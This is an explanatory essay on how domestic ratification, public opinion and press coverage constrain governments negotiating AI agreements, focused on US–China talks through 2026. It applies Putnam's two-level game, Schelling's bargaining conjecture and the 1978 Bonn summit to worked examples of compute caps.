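# Public opinion and press pressure as constraints on government negotiators of AI agreements

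## What are governments negotiating about AI, and who must approve it at home?

In international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), governments promise each other how their companies, laboratories and armed forces will build, test or use the technology. The most closely watched talks are between the United States and China, whose companies make most of the world's leading AI systems. Officials from the two countries first met formally on the subject in May 2024, and their presidents discussed it at three summits in 2026. The talks have so far produced statements of principle, a dialogue and a plan for a direct line for emergencies.

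Negotiators of such agreements bargain with a foreign government, but they also need acceptance at home. Legislators may have to vote, ministries have to write rules, companies have to comply, and voters and newspapers may turn against a leader who seems to have conceded too much. Political scientists use "ratification" to mean any domestic decision, formal or informal, that a government needs in order to approve an agreement or carry it out. Examples include a vote in the US Senate and a defence ministry's decision to rewrite its orders to match what the president promised. The legal vote alone is called formal ratification.

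### Limits on compute, on models and on weapons

Compute is the computing power, chiefly specialised chips in data centres, used to train and run AI systems. Training an advanced model takes thousands of these chips running together for weeks or months. Few firms can make the chips and large data centres are hard to hide, so advocates of limits see compute as the part of AI that inspectors could most easily count. The United States and China have not agreed to limit it. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, published a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the two countries would cap the scale of AI training and track chips to check that members complied. Washington's existing restrictions on chip sales to China are unilateral and not part of any such agreement.

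Safety commitments for advanced models cover what developers do before releasing a system and what governments tell each other when one goes wrong. On 10 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). This would be a modest commitment, because neither country would have to adopt the other's practices. A stronger one would set the tests in advance and bar the release of any model that failed them.

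Limits on military AI restrict what armed forces may leave to a machine. In November 2024, for example, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Many more governments are discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations.

These agreements would burden different groups at home. A cap on compute would cost chipmakers, data-centre owners and AI companies money, and a government would need legal power over private firms to enforce it. Testing rules would burden a small number of developers. A president can carry out a promise about nuclear launch decisions largely through orders to the armed forces, without any company's consent. So if the need for approval at home constrains AI agreements at all, it should constrain those on compute more than those on nuclear command.

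### The talks between the United States and China

The two governments recognised the need for formal talks in November 2023. The main steps since then are these:

- May 2024, Geneva: officials held the first official bilateral dialogue on AI. Its outcomes were modest, in the judgement of Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025).
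- November 2024, Lima: Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a paper on how to organise the renewed talks, described this as the only concrete bilateral understanding on AI up to that point.
- May 2026, Beijing: President Donald Trump and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.
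- September 2026, Washington: the two leaders established the dialogue and agreed to set up the AI incident channel, a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents.
- 18–19 November 2026, Shenzhen: Trump and Xi met on the second day of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. By the American account, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

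In Geneva, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* contrasted a team of American technical experts with a Chinese delegation that included political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing treated the meeting mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while Washington treated it as a specialised channel for managing risk. The dialogue did not continue after the administration changed in Washington. In September 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without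 another official dialogue.

Economic officials led the talks when they resumed. During the Beijing summit, Bessent spoke of a "protocol" that would, among other things, keep non-state actors from obtaining advanced models. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told the news agency AFP that discussing chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. In September, American and Chinese officials discussed AI during their eighth round of trade talks. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The choice of ministry matters for ratification because treasuries and commerce ministries answer to different domestic interests than foreign ministries and security councils do.

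The two governments published separate versions of the September terms. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted both texts, which are nearly identical apart from the name. In both, the purpose of the dialogue is to exchange views on risks and benefits, and the governments agree to establish a communication channel for incidents. The next exchange was due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House also said that both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text used "AI". The difference harms neither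 side, and it let each government use its preferred term with its own public.

Neither government defined what counts as an incident. Before the summit, the American side had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, but the White House fact sheet contains no such threshold. It was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. American officials were clearer about what they had not conceded. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump told reporters that the United States would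 not be "putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up its technology to China.

The Shenzhen talks produced one new understanding, on human involvement in military uses of AI, but no written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent described it to the television channel CNBC on 20 November, the day after the leaders met, and his wording varied during the interview, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The broad version would cover an air-defence system that picks its own targets, but the narrow one might not. More than a week after the meeting,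 neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

The Chinese account was more general. According to the report by the state news agency Xinhua carried in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for closer coordination against the security risks of AI and for keeping the technology under human control. The report does not mention military decisions. It neither contradicts nor confirms Bessent's account, so the evidence for a military agreement in Shenzhen comes from American officials.

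On 20 November, Trump also told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails" on AI, but he did not say what these would be, when they would come or how the two countries would apply them. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026), a report by the broadcaster NPR, treated the announcement as a change of course for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China catch up.

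The next occasion is the summit of the Group of 20 (G20) large economies in Miami in December 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that Trump and Xi expected to meet there, and by 5 December Trump was telling the press that Xi would come, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The United States, which hosts the summit, has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any result is more likely to come from the two leaders' conversation than from the group.

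The two sides also have not finished a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, which they agreed in September to sign. Progress was slow because US administration officials held differing views, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The memorandum is not about AI, but its delay is a small example of ratification in the wide sense, because US officials were still divided after the presidents had agreed to it.

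### Treaties, executive agreements and non-binding instruments

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, almost any binding written agreement between states is a treaty, whatever its title. American law uses the word more narrowly, for an agreement that the president submits to the Senate for approval by a two-thirds vote. An executive agreement is also binding under international law, but the president concludes it without that vote. A non-binding instrument is a joint statement or political commitment that creates no legal obligation. A government that breaks one may lose trust abroad or face criticism at home, but it has not broken international law.

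For a treaty, the US Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 attend, 34 can block it. After the Senate consents, the president still decides whether to ratify. An executive agreement can rest on a law that Congress has passed, on an earlier treaty or on the president's own constitutional powers. If it rests on a new law, simple majorities in both houses are enough. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 bars the executive from committing the country to militarily significant limits on its forces or armaments except by treaty or with legislation. President Richard Nixon therefore took the 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on strategic missiles to both houses of Congress. A binding limit on AI weapons could fall under the same rule. It is much less clear whether a cap on chips in commercial data centres would count as a limit on armaments.

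Non-binding instruments need no vote in Congress. Since 2023 the State Department has had to report significant ones to Congress, but this requirement does not give Congress a veto. Congress can still withhold funding or pass a contrary law, and a president who promised to restrain private AI companies would need a statute authorizing it.

The European Union has no separate category of executive agreement. Under Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Council, which represents the member governments, authorises negotiations and later concludes the agreement, and the European Commission usually negotiates it. The European Parliament must consent when an agreement covers a field in which it makes law jointly with the Council. The two passed the AI Act jointly, so a binding agreement on the safety of commercial models would probably need Parliament's consent.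 If the agreement also covers powers that the member states have kept, each state normally has to ratify it under its own constitution.

The EU approves agreements on military AI differently. National security remains the responsibility of the member states, and the Council generally acts by unanimity in common foreign and security policy, so one government can block an agreement. The European Parliament has no vote on non-binding texts, but even these need some approval. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission could not sign one with Switzerland without the Council's prior agreement.

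In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for the legislature between its yearly sessions, decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements. Under a 1990 law, these include agreements that conflict with existing Chinese law. The State Council, China's cabinet, approves a further set, and for minor agreements the department that signed only files the text. Non-binding statements need no legislative step. The Communist Party ranks above all these bodies and its central leadership directs foreign policy, so a Standing Committee vote is a poor guide to where in the system an agreement might meet resistance.

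None of the US–China steps on AI since 2024 has gone to a legislature for approval. This is consistent with leaders avoiding votes they might lose, but equally consistent with the simpler explanation that the two governments have agreed too little to need a vote. Distinguishing between such explanations requires asking whether an agreement's terms, form or existence would differ without the public and the press. For Shenzhen, the terms are the choice between "any" military decision and "major" operations, the form is a television interview instead of a signed text, and existence is whether the promised guardrails ever appear. None of these would differ if specialists and party elites settle these matters and the public follows them, or if rivalry between the two states explains the result. Trump's own reason for holding back suggests rivalry: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to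 each other."

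## How does the need for approval at home limit a negotiator?

Most research on this question builds on the two-level game, a model from *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam 1988) in which a government bargains with a foreign government and its own constituents at the same time. Constituents here are everyone at home whose support the government needs, including ministries, parties, firms and unions as well as voters. Robert Strauss, who negotiated trade agreements for the United States in the 1970s, said that he spent as much time bargaining with American industry, labour and Congress as with foreign governments.

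### The two tables

Putnam pictures a national leader seated between two tables. Foreign leaders sit across from him at the international table, and legislators, party figures, ministry officials, interest groups and his own political advisers sit behind him at the domestic table. A concession that makes sense at one table, such as raising energy prices, may be ruinous at the other. The leader can carry out only one deal, even if he describes it differently to each table, as Washington and Beijing did when they gave their AI dialogue two names.

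In the model, negotiators first reach a tentative agreement, and the constituents on each side then decide separately whether to ratify it. In practice the two stages overlap, because leaders consult their constituents beforehand and drop proposals they expect them to reject. Domestic opposition can therefore end talks without a vote. The American and Iranian governments both seem to have favoured an arms-for-hostages deal in the 1980s, for example, but the negotiations collapsed as soon as they became public.

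Both countries must ratify the same text, so an amendment by either one reopens the talks. Constituents therefore choose between the agreement as it stands and no agreement, even if they would have preferred different terms. Lynn Martin, a member of Congress, reasoned this way about the 1986 tax reform bill. She worried about what the bill would do, but she worried more about the existing tax code.

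Putnam's model does not require a democracy. Japan's armed forces had a special say in whether the country ratified the London Naval Treaty of 1930, and trade unions can defeat an austerity programme by refusing to cooperate. Putnam assumes only that an analyst can compare these different kinds of power on a common scale, which is a large assumption for China, where formal votes reveal little about who holds power.

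### Why win-sets must overlap

A country's win-set is all the agreements that would be ratified at home in a yes-or-no decision. Two governments can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap, and larger win-sets are more likely to overlap. Britain and Argentina negotiated over the Falklands for years before the 1982 war, but one government or the other rejected several tentative agreements for domestic reasons. In Putnam's reading, war became almost inevitable once it was clear that the two win-sets did not overlap.

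Suppose that the United States is negotiating with another country to cut the compute that each uses to train AI models, and that all 100 senators will vote on the result. One senator will accept a cut of at most 1 per cent, another at most 2 per cent, and so on up to 100 per cent. The other country insists on a cut of at least 30 per cent.

A cut of 30 per cent wins the votes of the 71 senators whose limit is 30 or higher. In general, a cut of *c* per cent wins 101 − *c* votes. A simple majority of 51 can therefore ratify any cut up to 50 per cent, but a two-thirds majority of 67 can ratify cuts only up to 34 per cent. If hostile press coverage lowers every senator's limit by 10 points, a cut of *c* per cent wins only 91 − *c* votes, and the largest cut that can be ratified falls to 40 per cent under a simple majority and 24 per cent under a two-thirds majority.

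| Rule | Votes needed | Largest cut ratified before the coverage | Largest cut ratified after it | Deals still possible after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 51 | 50% | 40% | 30% to 40% |
| Two-thirds | 67 | 34% | 24% | None |

After the coverage, 61 senators would still vote for a 30 per cent cut, which is a majority but six votes short of two-thirds. Under the two-thirds rule, a 5-point fall in the senators' limits is enough to block the deal, compared with 21 points under a simple majority. The effect of press coverage therefore depends partly on the legal form of the agreement.

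The effect of the hostile coverage also depends on how many senators are close to changing their minds. Suppose instead that 55 senators would accept cuts of up to 80 per cent and the other 45 would accept no more than 5, as might happen if each party's leaders had settled their party's position. The 30 per cent cut would then win a simple majority but not two-thirds, with or without the 10-point fall from the hostile coverage.

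The size of a win-set also affects the terms. In the first version of the example, the other country could press the Americans for a cut of 50 per cent under a simple majority but no more than 34 per cent under the two-thirds rule. This reasoning underlies the Schelling conjecture that a negotiator who is visibly constrained at home gets better terms abroad. The advantage disappears once the American ceiling falls below 30 per cent, because no cut is then acceptable to both sides.

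### Cheating and failing to deliver

Suppose the president promised the 30 per cent cut before the coverage, when 71 senators supported it, and lost the vote afterwards. The United States would have broken its promise without choosing to. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, in which a government fails to keep a promise because it could not get it ratified or carried out at home. In voluntary defection, a government could keep its promise but decides it would gain more by breaking it.

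Negotiators sometimes cannot deliver what they promise, and doubts about whether they can deliver may make other governments hesitate. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish the "American Selling Price", a way of valuing certain imports that raised the duty on them, but Congress refused to approve the change. Prime Minister Eisaku Sato of Japan could not deliver a promise on textiles that he had made to President Nixon. Between 1985 and 1987, German officials hesitated to coordinate economic policy with Washington because they doubted that the Reagan administration could cut its budget deficit, even if its promise to do so was sincere.

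The two kinds of failure call for different precautions. Governments that expect to deal with each other again have less reason to cheat, and inspectors can catch some of those that do. Neither repeated dealings nor inspections help when the president wants to keep the promise but lacks the votes in the Senate. The other side then needs evidence of how the Senate will vote. A government that doubts its partner can keep a promise will ask for more in return, and it may exaggerate its doubts to get a better offer.

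Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a government chose to break an agreement or couldn't get it approved at home, since a government that has decided to cheat can blame its legislature. This makes it harder to determine whether AI agreements are thin because of domestic pressure or because of rivalry between states. Lost votes are also a poor measure of the constraint. Putnam points out that negotiators who knew exactly what the win-sets were (the deals each side could get approved at home) would never submit a deal that was going to fail. When leaders judge their legislatures well, the need for approval mainly keeps them from proposing deals that would be rejected.

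### Who fears failure, and who takes part

In Putnam's account, the size of a win-set depends on the preferences and coalitions of constituents, the rules for ratification, and the strategies of the negotiators.

The most important factor in constituents' preferences is how much each would lose without an agreement. People who would lose little can more easily reject a deal that falls short of what they want, which makes the win-set smaller. For the same reason, workers in two-income households are more willing to strike than sole breadwinners. It follows that large, self-sufficient countries such as the United States should make fewer agreements than small, dependent ones and drive harder bargains when they do.

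In the compute example, senators' limits would depend heavily on what they expected to happen without a treaty. They might accept a deep cut if they expected an unrestrained race to end in disaster, but almost none if they expected the United States to win the race safely. New evidence about the dangers of AI could therefore enlarge the win-set without any change to the draft treaty.

The win-set also depends on which constituents take part. A chipmaker that stands to lose billions will follow the talks from the start, while most voters will not. Once politicians or newspapers make the issue prominent, more people join in, and Putnam argues that these newcomers often worry less about what happens if the talks fail. A deal that satisfied the early participants may then lack enough support. He thinks this happened with the Panama Canal treaties of the 1970s, when public controversy seems to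 have left both governments with less room to compromise. This risk is one reason most professional diplomats value secrecy.

Some leaders have expected publicity to help them. President Woodrow Wilson toured the United States in 1919 to win public backing for the Treaty of Versailles, hoping that wider attention would carry it through the Senate. He failed, but his reasoning was consistent with the model, in which publicity should enlarge the win-set if it mainly reaches people who fear having no agreement. The effect of press attention on an AI agreement therefore depends on whether the people it draws in fear AI without limits more than concessions to a rival.

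### Hawks and doves, or several factions

Putnam calls a conflict homogeneous when everyone at home wants the same thing and disagrees only about how hard to push for it. Hawks will risk a breakdown in the talks to get better terms, and doves will settle for less. His examples include the strategic arms talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. American negotiators did not have to worry that people at home would complain that a treaty cut Soviet forces too deeply. Better terms improved their chances of ratification, but they could expect little sympathy for their position among the other side's constituents. In such cases, division at home only raises the risk of involuntary defection, where a negotiator cannot keep an agreement because it fails to win approval at home.

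In a heterogeneous conflict, constituents want different things from the agreement. In 1919, some Americans opposed the Treaty of Versailles because it was too harsh on Germany and others because it was too lenient. A negotiator facing such critics cannot win them all over by getting more concessions from the other side, since harsher terms would gain some votes and lose others. But he may have allies abroad. German trade unions, for instance, may welcome American pressure on Berlin to spend more.

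Division can then make an agreement easier, as Putnam shows with a small example. There are two possible deals, A and B, and a simple majority decides:

- 45 per cent of constituents want A, and would rather have no agreement than B.
- 45 per cent want B, and would rather have no agreement than A.
- 10 per cent like B best, but would take A over no agreement.

If the government submits A, it passes with 55 per cent of the vote, from the first and third groups. If the government submits B instead, it also passes with 55 per cent, from the second and third groups, so both deals are in the win-set. Now suppose the country is more united, with 90 per cent in the first group and the same 10 per cent in the third. A would pass unanimously, but only 10 per cent would vote for B. If the foreign government can accept only B, the united country cannot sign an agreement, even though the divided country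 could.

The result depends on the flexible 10 per cent, because neither deal would have a majority in a country split evenly between the first two groups. It also depends on the voting rule: if ratification took two-thirds, the divided country could approve neither deal, while the united one could still approve A. Division at home is therefore much less useful to an American president who needs 67 senators than to a prime minister who needs half of a parliament.

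A cap on compute could fall into either class. If Americans see it purely as a contest with China, the cap resembles the Soviet arms talks, because nobody will object that China has given up too many chips. But chipmakers want to sell, defence officials want to keep a lead, and people worried about safety may want limits on American laboratories as well as Chinese ones. Putnam notes that even an arms agreement becomes heterogeneous when it trades one kind of weapon against another, because each armed service defends its own. Negotiators can change the kind of opposition they face by adding subjects to the talks.

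### Ratification rules

The US Senate's two-thirds rule is Putnam's main example of an institution that shrinks a win-set. President Jimmy Carter complained in his memoirs that the rule had caused worthy agreements to be rejected and had kept many treaties from reaching a vote. It also makes foreign governments warier of American promises.

Congress has sometimes changed its procedures to reassure other countries. After it refused to abolish the American Selling Price, they had little reason to bargain with American officials whose agreements Congress could reject in part. A 1974 trade law therefore guaranteed a vote on each trade agreement as a whole, without amendments. It also set up committees through which industries could follow the talks, advise the negotiators, and learn early on what trade-offs their demands would involve.

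Unwritten practices also affect the size of the win-set. A disciplined governing party enlarges it because the leader can count on the party's votes for a wide range of deals. The Japanese habit of seeking broad consensus before acting makes the win-set smaller. In some systems, an agreement needs approval at several levels. For instance, a change to the European Community's farm policy needed the consent of every member government, and each government had to satisfy its own parties and farmers.

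A government insulated from its constituents has more freedom to agree, but Putnam notes that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship cannot easily claim that public opinion rules out a concession. Kaarbo, in *The domestic politics of international negotiations*, reviewed earlier case studies of two-level games and found that their characteristics varied. She argued that researchers need to account for differences in state structures and policymaking. A finding about the US Senate may therefore be of little use for understanding the Politburo.

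### Linking issues at the Bonn summit

Negotiators can also enlarge the win-set, the range of agreements that would be approved at home, by drawing on their personal popularity or offering side payments, which are concessions at home on other matters. Each leader benefits when his counterpart is popular, because a popular counterpart can get a wider range of agreements ratified. But a leader who rouses the public to show foreigners his resolve may later find that the public rejects the compromise he needs.

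Putnam is most interested in the strategy of linking one issue to another, and his evidence for it is the Bonn economic summit of 16 and 17 July 1978. Western economies were recovering slowly from the 1973 oil crisis. The United States wanted West Germany and Japan to stimulate their economies so that their demand would help the others grow. The Germans and Japanese replied that they should not have to rescue spendthrifts. They complained that the United States imported too much oil, which it sold at home below the world price, and that the dollar was falling.

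The leaders agreed on a package. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt promised a stimulus of up to 1 per cent of West Germany's national product, and Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda promised new efforts to reach 7 per cent growth in Japan. Carter promised to raise US oil prices to the world level by the end of 1980, according to the declaration published by the G7 Information Centre.

According to Putnam, each government contained a faction that already wanted what foreigners were demanding but was too weak to get it. In Bonn, officials in the chancellor's office and the economics ministry favoured a stimulus, while the finance ministry, the central bank and a party in the governing coalition opposed it. Japan's trade ministry also favoured a stimulus, over its finance ministry's opposition. Carter's economic officials wanted higher oil prices, which his closest political aides did not want. American negotiators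 sometimes invited their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder.

The link between the issues gave these factions something to offer. Suppose most Americans oppose higher oil prices, but some would accept them in exchange for jobs in export industries. Congress cannot make that trade by itself, because the jobs depend on growth in Germany and Japan. A president who secures this growth through negotiation can win over enough opponents to get the deal approved at home. Nobody's preferences have changed, but the deal gives them an option that domestic politics alone could not provide. Putnam calls this synergistic linkage.

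In *Memorandum to President Carter*, written in the days before the Bonn summit, Vance, Blumenthal and colleagues advised the president that the other leaders faced the same kinds of political constraint on growth and trade as he did on energy. They set out two draft American statements, a stronger one in return for a firm German pledge from Schmidt and a weaker one in return for a vague pledge. They warned that a stronger statement would make Congress more likely to pass Senator Robert Dole's amendment to take away the president's power to impose fees on imported oil. They also wondered whether a visible success in Bonn might change that vote.

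The leaders also worried about their audiences during the final session. According to the State Department's *Minutes of the Bonn Economic Summit Meeting*, Fukuda objected to putting the 7 per cent target in the declaration because Japan would be the only country with a growth target and he would face criticism at home. He offered to let the others quote him on the figure instead. He then said he could accept a promise of growth 1.5 points above the previous year's, although he had already remarked that people could add this to the earlier rate and get almost the same target. Public opinion in Japan, or Fukuda's fear of it, affected the wording of the pledge much more than its substance.

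Carter had to persuade the other leaders that he could deliver what he promised. He sent Senator Robert Byrd to Bonn before the summit and discussed his political difficulties at length with Schmidt, to convince him that freeing oil prices was impossible at once but feasible by 1981. According to transcripts from the American Presidency Project, Carter told reporters during the summit that he hoped Congress would pass his energy policy without delay, and he said at the close that the leaders had been careful not to promise what they could not deliver.

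The governments kept most of their promises. Germany and Japan acted more than six months before Carter, who decided in April 1979 to free oil prices gradually by administrative order. By then Carter could have broken his pledge without losing what he had gained, yet Putnam reports that hardly anyone in the administration treated it as irrelevant. Domestic politics did affect the timing. American prices were to reach the world level only by October 1981, after the next presidential election and some nine months later than the declaration had said.

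Historians disagree about Schmidt's role. Reilly (2023), in *The Bonn Summit and the road to globalisation*, presents him as the strongest opponent of the Anglo-American plan, who gave way because of political pressure and his sense of the consequences of failure. Putnam believes that he privately wanted the stimulus and "let himself be pushed". The minutes fit Putnam's account quite well. Schmidt told Carter that he had been willing to name a figure of up to 1 per cent and that the American delegation had asked him to remove it. But he said this in the last session, when he already knew what he would get on energy, so it does not establish what he had wanted at the start.

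The size of the German concession is also uncertain. Vance and colleagues suspected that the package German officials were discussing included measures Germany would have taken anyway. Putnam grants that his central claim, that the governments would not have changed course without the summit, is harder to establish than the rest of the story. A deal that passes at home can still turn out badly. Frankel (2015) records that the Germans came to regret the bargain, and in 1985 the president of their central bank was still blaming it for a larger budget deficit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Platitudes, Pledges Likely at Bonn Talks*.

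The Bonn summit is only a partly encouraging precedent for AI talks, because its participants were allies. Pressure from an ally can strengthen the faction at home that agrees with it. Putnam expects pressure from an adversary to cause a backlash more often than pressure from an ally. A Chinese demand for limits on compute does little to help an American official who favours the same limits, and may hurt.

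### The leader's own veto

Towards the end of his article, Putnam drops the assumption that the negotiator is a go-between with no opinions. Leaders have policies of their own, and they depend on particular supporters whom they do not want to lose, so a leader can refuse an agreement that would have passed at home. Putnam cites evidence that perhaps 80 per cent of the American public and of the Senate would have accepted the Treaty of Versailles with certain reservations, and that Britain and France would have accepted those reservations. Wilson rejected them, and the United States never ratified the treaty.

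An AI agreement could fail in the same way if the president opposed it, even though the public and the legislature would accept it. That failure would not be evidence that opinion at home had constrained the president. Nobody can observe a win-set directly, so it is easy to conclude after any breakdown that the two win-sets did not overlap. Putnam calls the two-level game a metaphor and says that a testable version would need a theory of who holds power in each country.

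He does propose one test. If governments are playing on two levels, they should aim their offers at undecided constituents in the other country, even when a different concession would be worth more to that country as a whole. In AI talks, a Chinese offer to buy crops from the states of a few wavering senators would fit this prediction. An offer of broad value to the United States, aimed at no particular group, would not settle the question, because two governments that ignored each other's domestic politics could strike the same bargain.

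## Do tied hands bring better terms?

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), Thomas Schelling argued that a negotiator can gain by giving up some of his freedom to make concessions. This argument is the origin of the Schelling conjecture.

The argument assumes a range of possible deals that would leave both sides better off than no deal. Each side would concede rather than lose the deal, and each knows this about the other, so neither can convincingly insist on particular terms. The side that first makes itself unable to concede can choose the terms within that range.

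Schelling gives the example of a house sale. The buyer values the house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. If he just announces that limit, the seller will not believe him. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

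The seller's one way out is to go to the third person, threaten to sell at $16,000, and offer a small sum to cancel the bet. The third person would accept, because he collects nothing if the sale goes through at that price. The buyer's commitment therefore depends on how hard it is for the seller to reach the third person. Governments try the same thing when they lobby each other's legislatures. Putnam's example is Japanese officials visiting Congress to loosen the limits on what an American administration can accept.

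Schelling thought that governments often bargained this way. An American negotiator has a firm position if a law limits what he may offer and Congress will not meet in time to change it. Negotiators can also make statements that stir up public opinion against any concession. But both sides may do this at the same moment, like two people whose binding final offers cross in the mail. A negotiator may also commit himself to demanding more than the other side can give. In both cases the talks break down, although a deal was possible at the start.

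Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that as a graduate student he had the idea that negotiators can gain by tying their own hands, and that he then saw it confirmed continually during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. This is weak evidence, because he also admitted in 1956 that an observer can seldom tell whether a negotiator is using the tactic deliberately.

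### Constraints on one side and on both

A legislature that is harder to please than the leader does not always help him. König and Slapin (2004), in *Bringing Parliaments Back In*, describe a 1997 model by Helen Milner and Peter Rosendorff. As the legislature's attitude hardens in the model, the outcome first moves towards what the leader wants, then past it, until the terms reflect the legislature's wishes more than his. Terms that count as better for the country can therefore be worse in its leader's view.

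Most early models constrained only one of the two governments. Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, modeled constraints on both. He found that when one negotiator's constraint is tight and the other's is loose or moderate, the tightly constrained negotiator does better than if neither were constrained, and the other does worse.

The compute example from the previous section shows why. The Americans prefer a small cut in training compute and the other country a large one. The Senate will approve a cut of no more than 34 per cent, and the other country's legislature will approve no less than 30 per cent. Suppose the American president would personally accept a cut of up to 60 per cent, the other country's leader would accept one as small as 10 per cent, and the two leaders settle halfway between their limits.

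| Whose legislature must approve | Possible cuts | Halfway point |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% to 60% | 35% |
| American only | 10% to 34% | 22% |
| Other country's only | 30% to 60% | 45% |
| Both | 30% to 34% | 32% |

Having to satisfy the Senate improves the Americans' result by 13 points, whether or not the other leader also has a legislature to satisfy. The other country's legislature lowers the Americans' result by 10 points, so they end up only 3 points better off with both legislatures involved than with neither. When both are involved, the possible deals also lie within a band of 4 points, so a small change in the public mood in either country can end the talks.

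### What the other side knows

In the table, both governments know where the limits are, but in practice they usually do not. Suppose the American negotiator says he cannot go above 34 per cent because he needs 67 senators. The other government suspects that the president could instead send the agreement to both houses as ordinary legislation, which needs only simple majorities and would pass at 50 per cent. The other government can make one final demand.

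A deal at 34 per cent is worth 4 points to the other government, since the least it can accept is 30. A deal at 50 per cent is worth 20. If *p* is the chance that the Americans could really accept 50, demanding 50 is worth 20*p* on average. The other government will therefore demand 50 whenever 20*p* is greater than 4, that is, whenever it thinks the chance of a bluff is more than one in five. If the Americans were telling the truth, the talks fail and they lose the agreement because of their constraint.

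A tighter constraint makes this worse. If the true ceiling were 31 per cent, the honest offer would be worth only 1 point to the other government, and it would call the supposed bluff if it thought the chance of a bluff was above one in twenty.

Tarar's model also allows for such uncertainty, and some of its results are the opposite of Schelling's. In one, the two sides take so long to agree that both end up worse off than if neither had a constraint. But uncertainty does not always remove the advantage of being constrained.

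The effect of a domestic constraint also depends on who is uncertain about it. *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?* (Iida 1993) distinguishes a foreign government's uncertainty from uncertainty within the negotiator's own country. If only the foreign government is uncertain, the constraint may or may not add bargaining power, but it does not endanger ratification. If the negotiator is unsure what his own legislature will accept, he may sign a deal that it then rejects, though he may still do better on average than he would without the constraint.

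Leaders can also choose to create a constraint. Mo (1995), in *Domestic Institutions and International Bargaining*, asked when a negotiator would gain by giving someone at home a veto. If the foreign government does not know the negotiator's preferences, he will grant a veto to a surprisingly wide range of people, though not to someone whose views are very far from his. He does this partly because granting the veto gives the foreign government information it would not otherwise believe.

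Nearly all these models treat the legislature as facing one final vote. Humphreys objected in *Strategic Ratification* that legislators can often reject a deal and wait for the negotiators to return with another. In his model, two negotiators take turns making offers and resume bargaining if an agreement is rejected. The legislature may therefore reject a deal even if it prefers that deal to none. The foreign negotiator has to offer enough to make waiting unattractive, which generally helps the legislature's own negotiator, except in extreme cases where the negotiators are very impatient and there is little room for dividing the gains. Putnam suggests that Senator Henry Cabot Lodge may have voted against the Treaty of Versailles in 1919 in the hope of getting a better one.

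### Evidence from the European Union

The European Union is a good place to test the conjecture, because many governments negotiate the same text at once and have to satisfy different parliaments. König and Slapin studied the negotiation of the Amsterdam Treaty of 1997, which revised the Union's basic rules. They had data on what each government wanted on more than 200 questions. To estimate what each parliament would accept, they used opinion polls of the parties' voters and the size of the majority each country needed for ratification.

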